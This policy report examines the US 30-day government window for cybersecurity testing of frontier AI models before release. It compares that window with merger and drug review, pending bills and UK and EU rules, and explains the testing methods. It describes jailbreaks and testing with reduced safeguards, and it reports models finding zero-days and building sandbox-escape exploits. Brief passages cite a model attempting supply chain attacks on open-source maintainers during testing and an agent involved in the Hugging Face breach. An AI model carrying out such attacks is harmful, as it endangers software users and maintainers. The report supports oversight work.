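# Government cybersecurity testing of frontier AI models before release, and what a 30-day window can assure

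## What a pre-release testing window is and why governments want one

A pre-release testing window is a set period in which a government body may examine a frontier artificial intelligence (AI) model before its developer releases it. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. The examination mostly covers whether someone could use the model to break into computer networks, and how hard its developer has made that. The United States has had such a window since 2 June 2026, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Under the order, developers can give the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before providing them to other organisations.

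The American window is legally voluntary. The order published in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model in its section on frontier models, so a developer that declines to take part breaks no rule. A compulsory 30-day review has only been proposed, in the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026. The bill went to two House committees, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. But the government has other ways to put pressure on developers. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that, in the month of the order, export controls forced Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to withdraw two models from public use,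 and the administration asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to restrict the rollout of another.

### What officials want to find out

Officials want to know what a model can do in a cyberattack if nothing holds it back, and how well the developer's safeguards prevent misuse. Those safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering what goes in and out, monitoring accounts and restricting access. A single review can cover both questions. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the British government's testing of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 included benchmark tests, simulated attacks and an assessment of safeguards. Either answer is of little use alone, because a model that can take over a company's network is less dangerous to the public if it reliably refuses to try, and a model with no hacking ability does little harm even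 without safeguards.

Much of the concern about models' capabilities involves zero-days, software flaws unknown to those who could fix them. Suppose a web browser contains an error that lets a hostile page run programs on a visitor's computer. Until the browser's maker learns of the error, no update will fix it, and whoever finds it first can use it against anyone with that browser. But an attack takes more than one flaw, so testers also use a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which a model can try a whole attack without hurting anyone. One British range imitates a corporate network, and an attack on it requires 32 steps. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) estimates that the same work would take a human 20 hours.

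How well a model does on such a range depends partly on elicitation, the work of getting it to show its full ability. A model that fails to break into a server in one attempt may succeed once testers give it a command line, better instructions and enough computing power for a hundred attempts. Safeguards can also hide a model's ability, because testers can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have written the attack code. They therefore often test a reduced-safeguard version, a copy with some of the protections switched off. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, says it runs cyber tests with developers' classifiers (filters that detect and block dangerous requests) disabled to measure a model's maximum capability. It acknowledges that developers do not offer models to the public in that condition.

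Testing a model's safeguards requires leaving them on. Testers look for a jailbreak, an input that makes the model give help its safeguards should block. A model might refuse a plain request for a password-stealing program but write one when the user says it is homework for a security course. A universal jailbreak works across many requests, which makes it far more valuable to an attacker than one that works once.

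Testers examine a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved at one point in its training. A developer could give testers the copy it saved on 1 June, continue training, and release the copy it saved on 25 June.

Besides allowing testing, a window can let defenders use the model before attackers get it. Ball and Frazier write that developers understand what their models can do weeks or months before the institutions that have to defend against misuse can prepare, and that this gap is widening. With early access, a software maker can use the model to find and fix flaws in its own code. Organisations that receive a model before the public for such work are called trusted partners.

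Ball and Frazier also describe how the government might act on a test result. If CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, concluded that a model would expose public or private systems to attack, it would pass its finding to CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian networks. If CISA's director then judged that a significant incident was likely to occur imminently, the director could draw on a federal response fund to pay for vulnerability assessments, threat hunting and network protection. Their example is a model with strong hacking skills that is released days before the November elections. Even if nobody used it against an election office, they argue, the losing side could plausibly claim that somebody had, and a routine testing period would make that claim harder to sustain.

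Testers benefit from secrecy, but defence works best when many people have the tool. Doc McConnell, head of policy and compliance at the security firm Finite State, told the trade publication SC Media that classified benchmarks, nondisclosure requirements and early-access pilots would delay getting the models to defenders who could use them now.

### The testing bodies

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the developers' main point of contact in the US government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and was founded under President Joe Biden as the AI Safety Institute. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports, and the centre's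 web page now uses the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to that page, the centre leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. Most of the documents from 2026 use the name CAISI.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, is involved when the work is classified. Under the executive order, its director decides which models have enough cyber capability to count as "covered frontier models", the only models the 30-day window applies to. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has a more defensive role, helping civilian agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and utilities, protect their systems.

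Britain's counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has evaluated frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It sometimes works with CAISI, including on models that have already been released. The two bodies jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, after its release on 16 July 2026. According to their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot planned to make the model open-weight by 27 July, which would let anyone download its parameters, run it and alter it.

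### How the window came about

Government testing before release began under private agreements. CAISI's predecessor announced its first, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, as MeriTalk notes. That December, the British and American institutes reported on their joint pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model. The UK AI Security Institute also lists a pre-deployment evaluation of an upgraded Claude. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these arrangements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests.

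Biden had also tried to make testing compulsory. His 2023 executive order on AI required it under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Trump rescinded the order when he returned to office in January 2025. Ball and Frazier doubt that the Act could support a mandatory review today. Its information-gathering powers are mainly for inspecting companies' books and finding weak points in supply chains, and are poorly suited to forcing a company to hand over an AI model. Ball and Frazier consider the other candidate statutes even weaker. This is one reason why an administration that wanted early access to models might request it rather than require it.

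In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. It instead supplied the model to selected organisations and, after negotiations with the White House, to the federal government. According to the trade outlet Cybersecurity Dive, Anthropic's announcement led the White House to reconsider its hands-off approach. The model had found thousands of zero-days across major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The UK AISI found that Mythos could carry out the 32-step network attack with some reliability, which Ball and Frazier cite in response to observers who dismissed Anthropic's caution as publicity. This finding independently supports the claim that the model was dangerous, though a simulated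 attack cannot confirm how many flaws the model found in real software.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called this a sharp change from the administration's earlier policy of rapid innovation without guardrails. The announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, is the fullest public description of how the arrangement works. CAISI may evaluate models both before and after they become public. Developers frequently supply versions with "reduced or removed safeguards", evaluators from other agencies can take part, and testing can take place in classified settings. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had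 been renegotiated and remained in force. The arrangement as described sets no fixed number of days for testing.

The 30-day limit came out of a dispute over the executive order. Trump was due to sign a version on 21 May but called off the ceremony, telling reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it". SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), citing press reports, attributes the decision to objections from several prominent technology executives. The draft had a review period of up to 90 days. Industry representatives argued that this would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Companies reportedly wanted 14 days, according to SC Media, and Ball and Frazier had suggested two or three weeks. The order that Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

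Accounts differ on whether the 90 days would have been compulsory. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the draft as "mandatory testing", whereas EDUCAUSE and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, both describe a voluntary review. There may have been more than one draft. Tom's Hardware mentions an early, unsigned version that would have made vetting mandatory, and the 90-day text could be a later, softer one. Either way, thirty days does not match the known length of any test, and it looks like a compromise between officials who wanted time and companies with products to launch.

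### When a test result amounts to assurance

Assurance means evidence good enough to change or justify a decision. A government can run many tests in a month and still have little assurance. A test result qualifies if it is correct, still applies to the model as released, and could change or justify a decision.

It is easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can, but if it fails, the testers know only that it failed with the tools, instructions and budget they gave it. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the UK AISI's advice to always interpret estimates of cyber risk in light of the computing budget behind them, and its remark that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Likewise, testers who find no jailbreaks might have found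 some with better tools or a larger budget.

A test can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. Devin Lynch, a former official at the White House Office of the National Cyber Director, wrote of the May agreements that "capability assessments are only as good as the threat models behind them". A threat model describes who might attack, how and why. Lynch wanted CAISI to publish what it tests for. John Watters, chief executive of the security company iCOUNTER, told SC Media that a review should look at how much a model speeds up an attacker, because tasks that used to take weeks can now take hours and a list of the model's skills would not show that.

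A test finding may also be out of date by the time the model is released. After officials examine a checkpoint, further training may add a skill, a new filter may block a jailbreak, or a careless change may make a new one possible. Results from a version with reduced safeguards help show what someone who got past the model's protections could do with it, but they are a poor guide to what an ordinary user will get from it. Diana Kelley, chief information security officer at Noma Security, told SC Media that the risk keeps changing after release, especially when companies connect a model to their data, their identity systems or software that can execute code.

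Even a correct and current finding is worth little unless someone can act on it. A developer might postpone a launch, strengthen a filter or give the model to fewer partners, and an agency might repair its own systems first. A reassuring result is also useful if it gives good grounds for going ahead. But a result that arrives after the launch can't inform the decision to launch, and under the voluntary order the developer decides whether to release the model, whatever officials find. The Congressional Research Service says the order could leave gaps if major developers don't take part or if the government defines covered models too narrowly. In those cases, officials would have no finding to act on.

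Kelley thinks voluntary schemes can work when they create real accountability. She cites as a precedent coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which researchers report flaws privately to a software maker before publishing them. She said the practice began largely as a courtesy and became more effective once organisations added clear reporting channels, response deadlines, legal protection for researchers and public accountability.

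## How the rules set the trigger, the clock and the outcome

Executive Order 14409 allows the government up to 30 days with a model, but it has no rule for what happens when that period ends. If officials find something alarming on day 29, the order still allows the developer to release the model on day 31. A law could make release depend on the reviewers' decision, but it would then need a rule for what happens if they don't reach one. The bills before Congress differ on this, on which models to cover, and on when the review period starts.

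### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Section 3 of the order deals with frontier models. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to produce a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for giving the government access, according to the Federal Register text. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role.

Clause (a) sets the trigger by calling for a "classified benchmarking process", a secret set of tests for comparing models, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models are covered after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, CISA's director and officials from the Department of War. NIST is not among those consulted, even though its CAISI is the developers' main contact in government. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's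 AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the final decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body.

Developers can't look up the threshold because it is classified. A public test would show attackers which skills worry the NSA and let developers tune their models to score just below the threshold. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the NSA treats similar models alike. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* discusses the classified threshold as a gap in transparency and accountability. The agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so they also decide how much a developer learns about its own result.

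The order directs the agencies to run the tests whether or not companies like it, but it doesn't require any company to hand over an unreleased model. Breaking Defense's (2026) report that developers can't opt out of the NSA's benchmarking is therefore only partly right, because a developer can prevent testing before release by withholding the model. Once a model is on the market, the NSA could test it by using it like any other customer.

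Under the voluntary framework in clause (b), developers can first ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. Coverage depends on the model's abilities, so someone has to test them to find out. The order does not specify whether the days spent on that test count towards the 30-day window.

Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". News reports often gave a different endpoint. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) placed the access 30 days before release to the public, and Breaking Defense wrote of 30 days "prior to publication". The Congressional Research Service and MeriTalk both correctly give the endpoint as release to trusted partners.

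Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and software companies on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 December. The government's window would fall in September. The developer could keep training the model through October and November, and the order doesn't guarantee officials a second examination. If the 30 days ended at public release instead, officials would examine a version much closer to the final one, but the banks and software companies would have had the model for a month before the examination began. The wording doesn't cover a developer that releases directly to the public, although it could presumably count the 30 days back from its launch date.

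Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gives officials access for three days still complies with the order. The period counts back from the developer's planned release date, so the developer controls when it starts and ends. If the company moves its release up by ten days in response to a competitor's launch, officials lose ten days of access, and the order provides no extension.

The same clause makes access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. A frontier model's parameters are a file that a thief could copy, and testers may also learn how the developer trained the model and how its safeguards work. Insider risk is the danger that an official or contractor with legitimate access leaks the parameters or this information. Restrictions on use might, for example, prevent a testing agency from using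 the model in its own operations. Companies would be reluctant to take part without such protections, but nondisclosure terms can keep officials from publishing what they find. The order leaves the actual terms to the framework.

The last part of clause (b) lets developers work with the government to choose which trusted partners get early access next, but it doesn't give officials a veto.

Clause (c) bars officials from using section 3 to require a license, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model. But a later part of the order preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, including the export controls that the government used against Anthropic in June. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company couldn't sue under it if officials kept its model for 45 days. A president can revoke the whole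 arrangement with a signature, as Trump did with Biden's order.

### The framework of August 2026

The order's 60 days ended on 1 August. The administration finalised the framework that month and kept it secret. *United States*, a late-November survey of frontier AI rules by the lawyer Tam, lists the government's framework for cybersecurity evaluations among the administration's voluntary, industry-led measures. The framework therefore appears to be voluntary, as the order intended.

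The secrecy affects the details more. The order doesn't define "access", which could mean a login to the finished product or a copy of the model on a government machine. It also doesn't specify how officials report a finding or what happens when a developer disputes one. A company that has seen the framework may know the answers, but everyone else has to infer them from the order, CAISI's public description of its May agreements, and how the government has treated particular models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) goes as far as treating the administration's current approach as licensing in practice.

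An unpublished document is also a weak basis for enforcement. American administrative law generally stops an agency from penalising anyone under a rule it should have published but didn't, unless that person had actual notice of the terms. The companies in the scheme presumably have such notice, but a new developer that has never dealt with the government might not.

### What silence means in merger and drug law

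Two much older American reviews also start with 30 days, and both have a rule for what happens if the reviewers don't respond.

The first is merger review under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976. Companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then wait. In most deals, the 30 days start once both agencies have complete filings from both sides. If the agencies do nothing, the waiting period expires and the companies may merge. This is a weak form of consent, because the agencies can still challenge the merger afterwards, and companies that haven't completed the deal within a year have to file again.

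If the agencies are worried, they can send a second request, a demand for documents and data that can take months to answer. The companies must keep waiting, and for most deals a new 30-day period starts only when they have substantially complied, so answering slowly delays the merger. Once the second period ends, though, the agencies need a court order to stop the companies from merging.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar clock for the first trials of a new drug in people. The company submits its laboratory and animal results, manufacturing details and a plan for the trial. Under the FDA's regulations, the application takes effect 30 days after the agency receives it unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, so here too the company can proceed if it hears nothing. The FDA can also let the trial begin sooner.

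However, the FDA can impose a hold without going to court. One permitted ground is that the application contains too little information to judge the risk to participants, so an applicant can't gain by leaving things out. After a hold, the company sends its corrections and the FDA is supposed to answer within 30 days, but the trial no longer goes ahead by default if the answer is late. It has to wait until the agency lifts the hold.

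The history of the rule for selling new drugs, as opposed to testing them, shows why it matters what happens when a review period ends without a decision. Under a 1938 law, an application to market a new drug took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA acted. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer who reviewed the sedative thalidomide from 1960, thought the evidence of its safety was inadequate. She kept it off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Meanwhile, thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Since Congress changed the law in 1962, companies have had to wait for the FDA's approval before selling a new drug, however long the agency takes.

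If applications are approved automatically when the agency misses its deadline, an understaffed agency will let some through unexamined, and an applicant may benefit from being slow or confusing. If a product instead needs the agency's explicit approval, delay hurts the applicant and the people who would have benefited from the product, and the agency is under less pressure to decide. After years of complaints about slow drug approvals, Congress in 1992 let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, the FDA committed to target times for its reviews, but a drug still isn't approved automatically when the agency misses its target.

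The right default also depends on whether anyone can undo a mistake. A court can break up a merged company, though with difficulty, and the FDA can stop a trial after the first few patients. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so the case for requiring explicit approval is stronger for open-weight models.

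### The American AI Security Act

Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would make the review compulsory and attach a consequence to it. According to MeriTalk, the bill would direct the Commerce Department to write regulations for "covered foundation models" with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The review would also be broader than the executive order's, covering both cyberattacks and whether a model could help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

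The review would last 30 days, and the government could extend it by another 30. It could do so only once, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, which covered Gottheimer's announcement of the bill on 18 September. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could deploy the model without waiting for the result.

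Under the bill, as under merger law, the developer may therefore go ahead if the government doesn't object in time. An objection would work more like a clinical hold, since it would bind the developer without the NSA first having to persuade a judge. But unlike merger law, the bill as reported doesn't protect reviewers from losing time to slow answers. Suppose the NSA asks on day 20 for a reduced-safeguard version of the model, and the developer takes three weeks to produce it. The version arrives on day 41, which leaves the testers 19 days even with the extension. The Commerce Department's regulations could fix this by stopping the clock while a request is outstanding, or by starting it only when the submission is complete.

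A recommendation could also hold a model back for much longer than 60 days. A developer might add a stronger filter against requests for attack code within a week, but if the NSA recommended waiting until hospitals had repaired a certain flaw, the release date would depend on how quickly they did so. An NSA team running out of time would have a reason to issue a broad recommendation on the last day, because the developer could release the model freely if the deadline passed without one. The developer would need some way to contest such a recommendation.

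A developer that made a "substantial modification" to a model would need a new review before deploying it again. This addresses changes made after officials have seen the model, but the rule's effect depends on what counts as substantial. Under a narrow definition, a developer could add months of training without another review. A developer that updated its model every six weeks would, under a broad definition, spend 30 of every 42 days under review, even if the government never asked for an extension.

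Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing can't replace national security oversight. He told an audience in Washington on 17 November that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to take over the government's role. Several of his colleagues have written bills that rely on such organisations.

### The other bills

Three other proposals, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, would put the regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, as Hashim and colleagues explain. None of them would override stronger state laws.

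Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, followed by a discussion draft. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, including a company's own internal use. These evaluators could follow a model through its training, so they would depend less on a short period before launch. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and to maintain meaningful human oversight of their work.

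According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill includes civil penalties and emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Beyer said the sponsors were still asking experts to comment on the text. The emergency power would begin almost at once, but most of the other provisions would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. Under the current draft, officials could order a model stopped long before the system for testing models was in place.

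Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, Targeted News Service reports. The bill would create a full licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would test the models, and officials at a separate body would decide whether to approve them. When a law requires approval, as drug law has since 1962, a regulator's failure to respond blocks release unless the law also provides for automatic approval after a deadline.

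The older FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, has a trigger that developers can calculate themselves. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting the original training run and any later substantial modification. A model trained with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations would fall below the threshold, but a substantial modification using another 0.2 × 10²⁶ would bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is above it. Developers that spent more on AI over the previous 36 months face stricter duties.

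A count of operations is public and predictable, and a company knows it before anyone has tested the model. But it measures how much computing went into a model and only indirectly what the model can do. A threshold based on it could miss a model that took little computing to train but is unusually good at hacking, and could cover a huge model with no hacking skill. The executive order's ability-based threshold avoids that mistake, but it requires a test before anyone knows whether the rules apply.

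The FRONTIER Act also calls for a different kind of review from the executive order. Under the July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan), licensed independent organisations assess how a very large developer manages risk overall, including its safety framework, governance, risk monitoring and response to the risks it detects. Their work doesn't have to fit between the completion of one model and its launch. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the July version would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". That standard is demanding for a cyber finding, because a model that makes break-ins somewhat easier for thousands of criminals may do great harm without any single imminent catastrophe.

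Trahan published a summary of her revision on 19 November. The July bill would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that the revision would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal one, and that its full text was not yet out. Hashim and colleagues call the revision the least prescriptive of the three bills because it has no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, a Republican, is not formally a sponsor of the revision, so SAFE is the only one of the three with support from both parties.

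The table compares these bills with the executive order and Gottheimer's bill. Hashim and colleagues give no number of review days for SAFE, MONITOR or FRONTIER. The trigger and blocking power listed for FRONTIER come from the July version.

| Measure | Trigger | Start of the clock | What the developer hands over | Extension | What happens at expiry | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
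| Executive Order 14409 (in force, voluntary) | Cyber ability above a classified threshold | Up to 30 days before planned release to other trusted partners | Access to the model | None | Developer may release | Nobody under the order |
| American AI Security Act (House bill) | First release of a covered model, or deployment after substantial modification | 30-day review before deployment | Model access; information on training, safety tests and deployment plans | One, of 30 days | Developer may deploy if the government has not finished | NSA, through its recommendations |
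| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Internal or external deployment of a frontier model | No fixed period reported | Access for government evaluators inside the company | None reported | Model must still meet federal standards | Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act (Senate bill) | Release of an advanced model | No fixed period reported | Evidence for independent verifiers | None reported | No release without approval | Regulator in the Commerce Department |
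| FRONTIER Act (House bill under revision) | More than 10²⁶ training operations, with further tiers by spending | No launch review; assessment of the company | Safety framework and evidence of risk management, to independent assessors | None reported | No launch approval to wait for | Commerce Secretary, on imminent catastrophic risk |

In September, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill for an AI Safety Board, which had a 45-day clock. That month, Senate negotiators were also working on a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Unlike the three bills above, the draft would override state AI laws.

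The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would start its clock after an incident rather than before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that companies would have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order them to slow or shut down the system, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. In July, an agent built on OpenAI's models was involved in a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. The bill would not have covered that breach, because it began during a test and the model being tested was unreleased.

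None of these bills is law, and any that Congress hasn't passed when the current session ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Their prospects may improve after that. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports incoming Democratic majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Those majorities are large enough to pass a bill in the House but not to override a veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects pressure for rules on frontier models but is unsure of the scope and timing of any law under divided government. WLRN reports that in September Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", which suggests that he wouldn't readily sign a licensing law.

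### Britain and the European Union

Britain has no compulsory review before release. The UK AI Security Institute tests models that developers agree to provide. No British statute sets a period for the tests or lets the institute stop a launch, so a developer can release its model before, during or after them. The institute's influence comes from what it tells developers privately and what it publishes.

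The European Union has stronger powers, but it doesn't make developers wait before they put a model on the market. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model meets the conditions for "systemic risk", or after it becomes clear that the model will. The law presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's figure.

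Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents from the developer. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. If it finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

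This gives the Commission as much time as it needs and lets it return to a model after an update without a new trigger. But the public may have the model during the evaluation. A late order can still cut off access to a model on the developer's servers. If the model is open-weight, the order can stop the developer from distributing it further, but it cannot stop people from using copies they already have.

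### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to press reports, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Like the executive order, the accord is voluntary, and it doesn't change the 30-day window.

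A few days later, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Hashim and colleagues report that by early December the force had given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. A company could meet that deadline without a completed audit. An auditor's main job would also differ from a government tester's. It could check whether a company follows its own safety procedures throughout the year, including between launches, but the NSA would still decide whether a model counts as covered.

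## What capability tests can show in thirty days

Executive Order 14409 and Gottheimer's bill both depend on someone measuring what a model can do in a cyberattack. Testers set the model short hacking puzzles, ask it to find flaws in real software, and let it attack simulated networks. One attempt takes from minutes to a couple of days, so testers can fit many into a month. A single success shows that the model can do the task, and it may come on the first day. Showing that the model can't do the task takes far longer, and some doubt remains however many attempts fail.

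### Short hacking puzzles

In a capture-the-flag challenge, testers hide a "flag", a string of letters and numbers, in a small computer system and ask the model to retrieve it. The model might have to work out how a program checks passwords without seeing its source code, or exploit a flaw in a badly written website to read its database. Software called a scaffold runs the commands the model writes and shows it the results. Scoring is easy because testers only have to check whether the model produced the right string.

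A model may solve a puzzle once and fail the next time, so testers repeat each puzzle and report the share of attempts that succeed. The UK AI Security Institute sorts its puzzles into four levels of difficulty. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes tests in April 2026, with an average of five attempts at the harder puzzles. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time at the expert level, where no model had completed a puzzle before April 2025.

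Each of those attempts could use up to 50 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. UK AISI sets its limit in tokens, not hours, but a later test suggests how long an attempt might take. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra typically used about 73 million tokens over 15 hours on a simulated network, and at that pace 50 million would take about ten hours. Testers can run many puzzles at once, so with enough computing power even a large collection fits into a few days.

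The method predates the American 30-day window. When US AISI (2024), CAISI's predecessor, tested OpenAI's o1 before release, it used Cybench, a public collection of puzzles. It also reviewed transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did.

UK AISI also uses puzzles to estimate how fast models are improving. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the longest puzzles the model can solve 80 percent of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or nearly a sixfold increase each year. The institute made that estimate in February, three months after it had put the doubling time at eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better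 than either trend predicted.

These figures are rough. Human experts have attempted just over a third of the puzzles under timed conditions, and the times for the rest are experts' guesses. The trend is also based on few models, although leaving out any one of them still gives a February estimate of between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, has found a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering tasks.

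A puzzle tests one skill at a time, in a system designed to be breakable. Real software may have no flaw to find, and a real attack requires a long series of steps that depend on each other.

### Flaws in real software

To test whether a model can find zero-days, testers give it real programs with no planted flaws. They check whether it finds a flaw and whether it can write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the victim wouldn't allow. A model that crashes a browser has found a possible weakness. If it can run its own commands inside the browser, it is much closer to taking over the computer, but it still has to escape the sandbox, a barrier that keeps web pages away from the rest of the machine.

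Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, had GPT-6 Astra look for software flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how the model found a memory error in the part of a common browser that runs JavaScript, and used it to execute code inside the browser. But Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so this flaw alone would not let an attacker take over an ordinary user's computer. Astra also found a flaw in what was then the latest release of another program, which would let someone with network access run commands on a vulnerable server.

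OpenAI went further in its own tests, where Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page file. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI concluded from these results that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's safety framework.

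A model that finds nothing in a real program may have missed a flaw, or there may have been none to find. Testers can avoid this problem by using older versions of programs, with flaws that have since been found and fixed. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of this ability. However, a model may have read about published flaws during training, so part of such a score could come from memory. Flaws published after the model's training data ended make a fairer test.

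This kind of test has no natural end point, because testers can always let the model search for another day. They also need time to reproduce each claimed flaw, check that it is new and report it privately to the software's maker. A model that produces hundreds of claims can keep a team busy for weeks.

### Attacks on a simulated network

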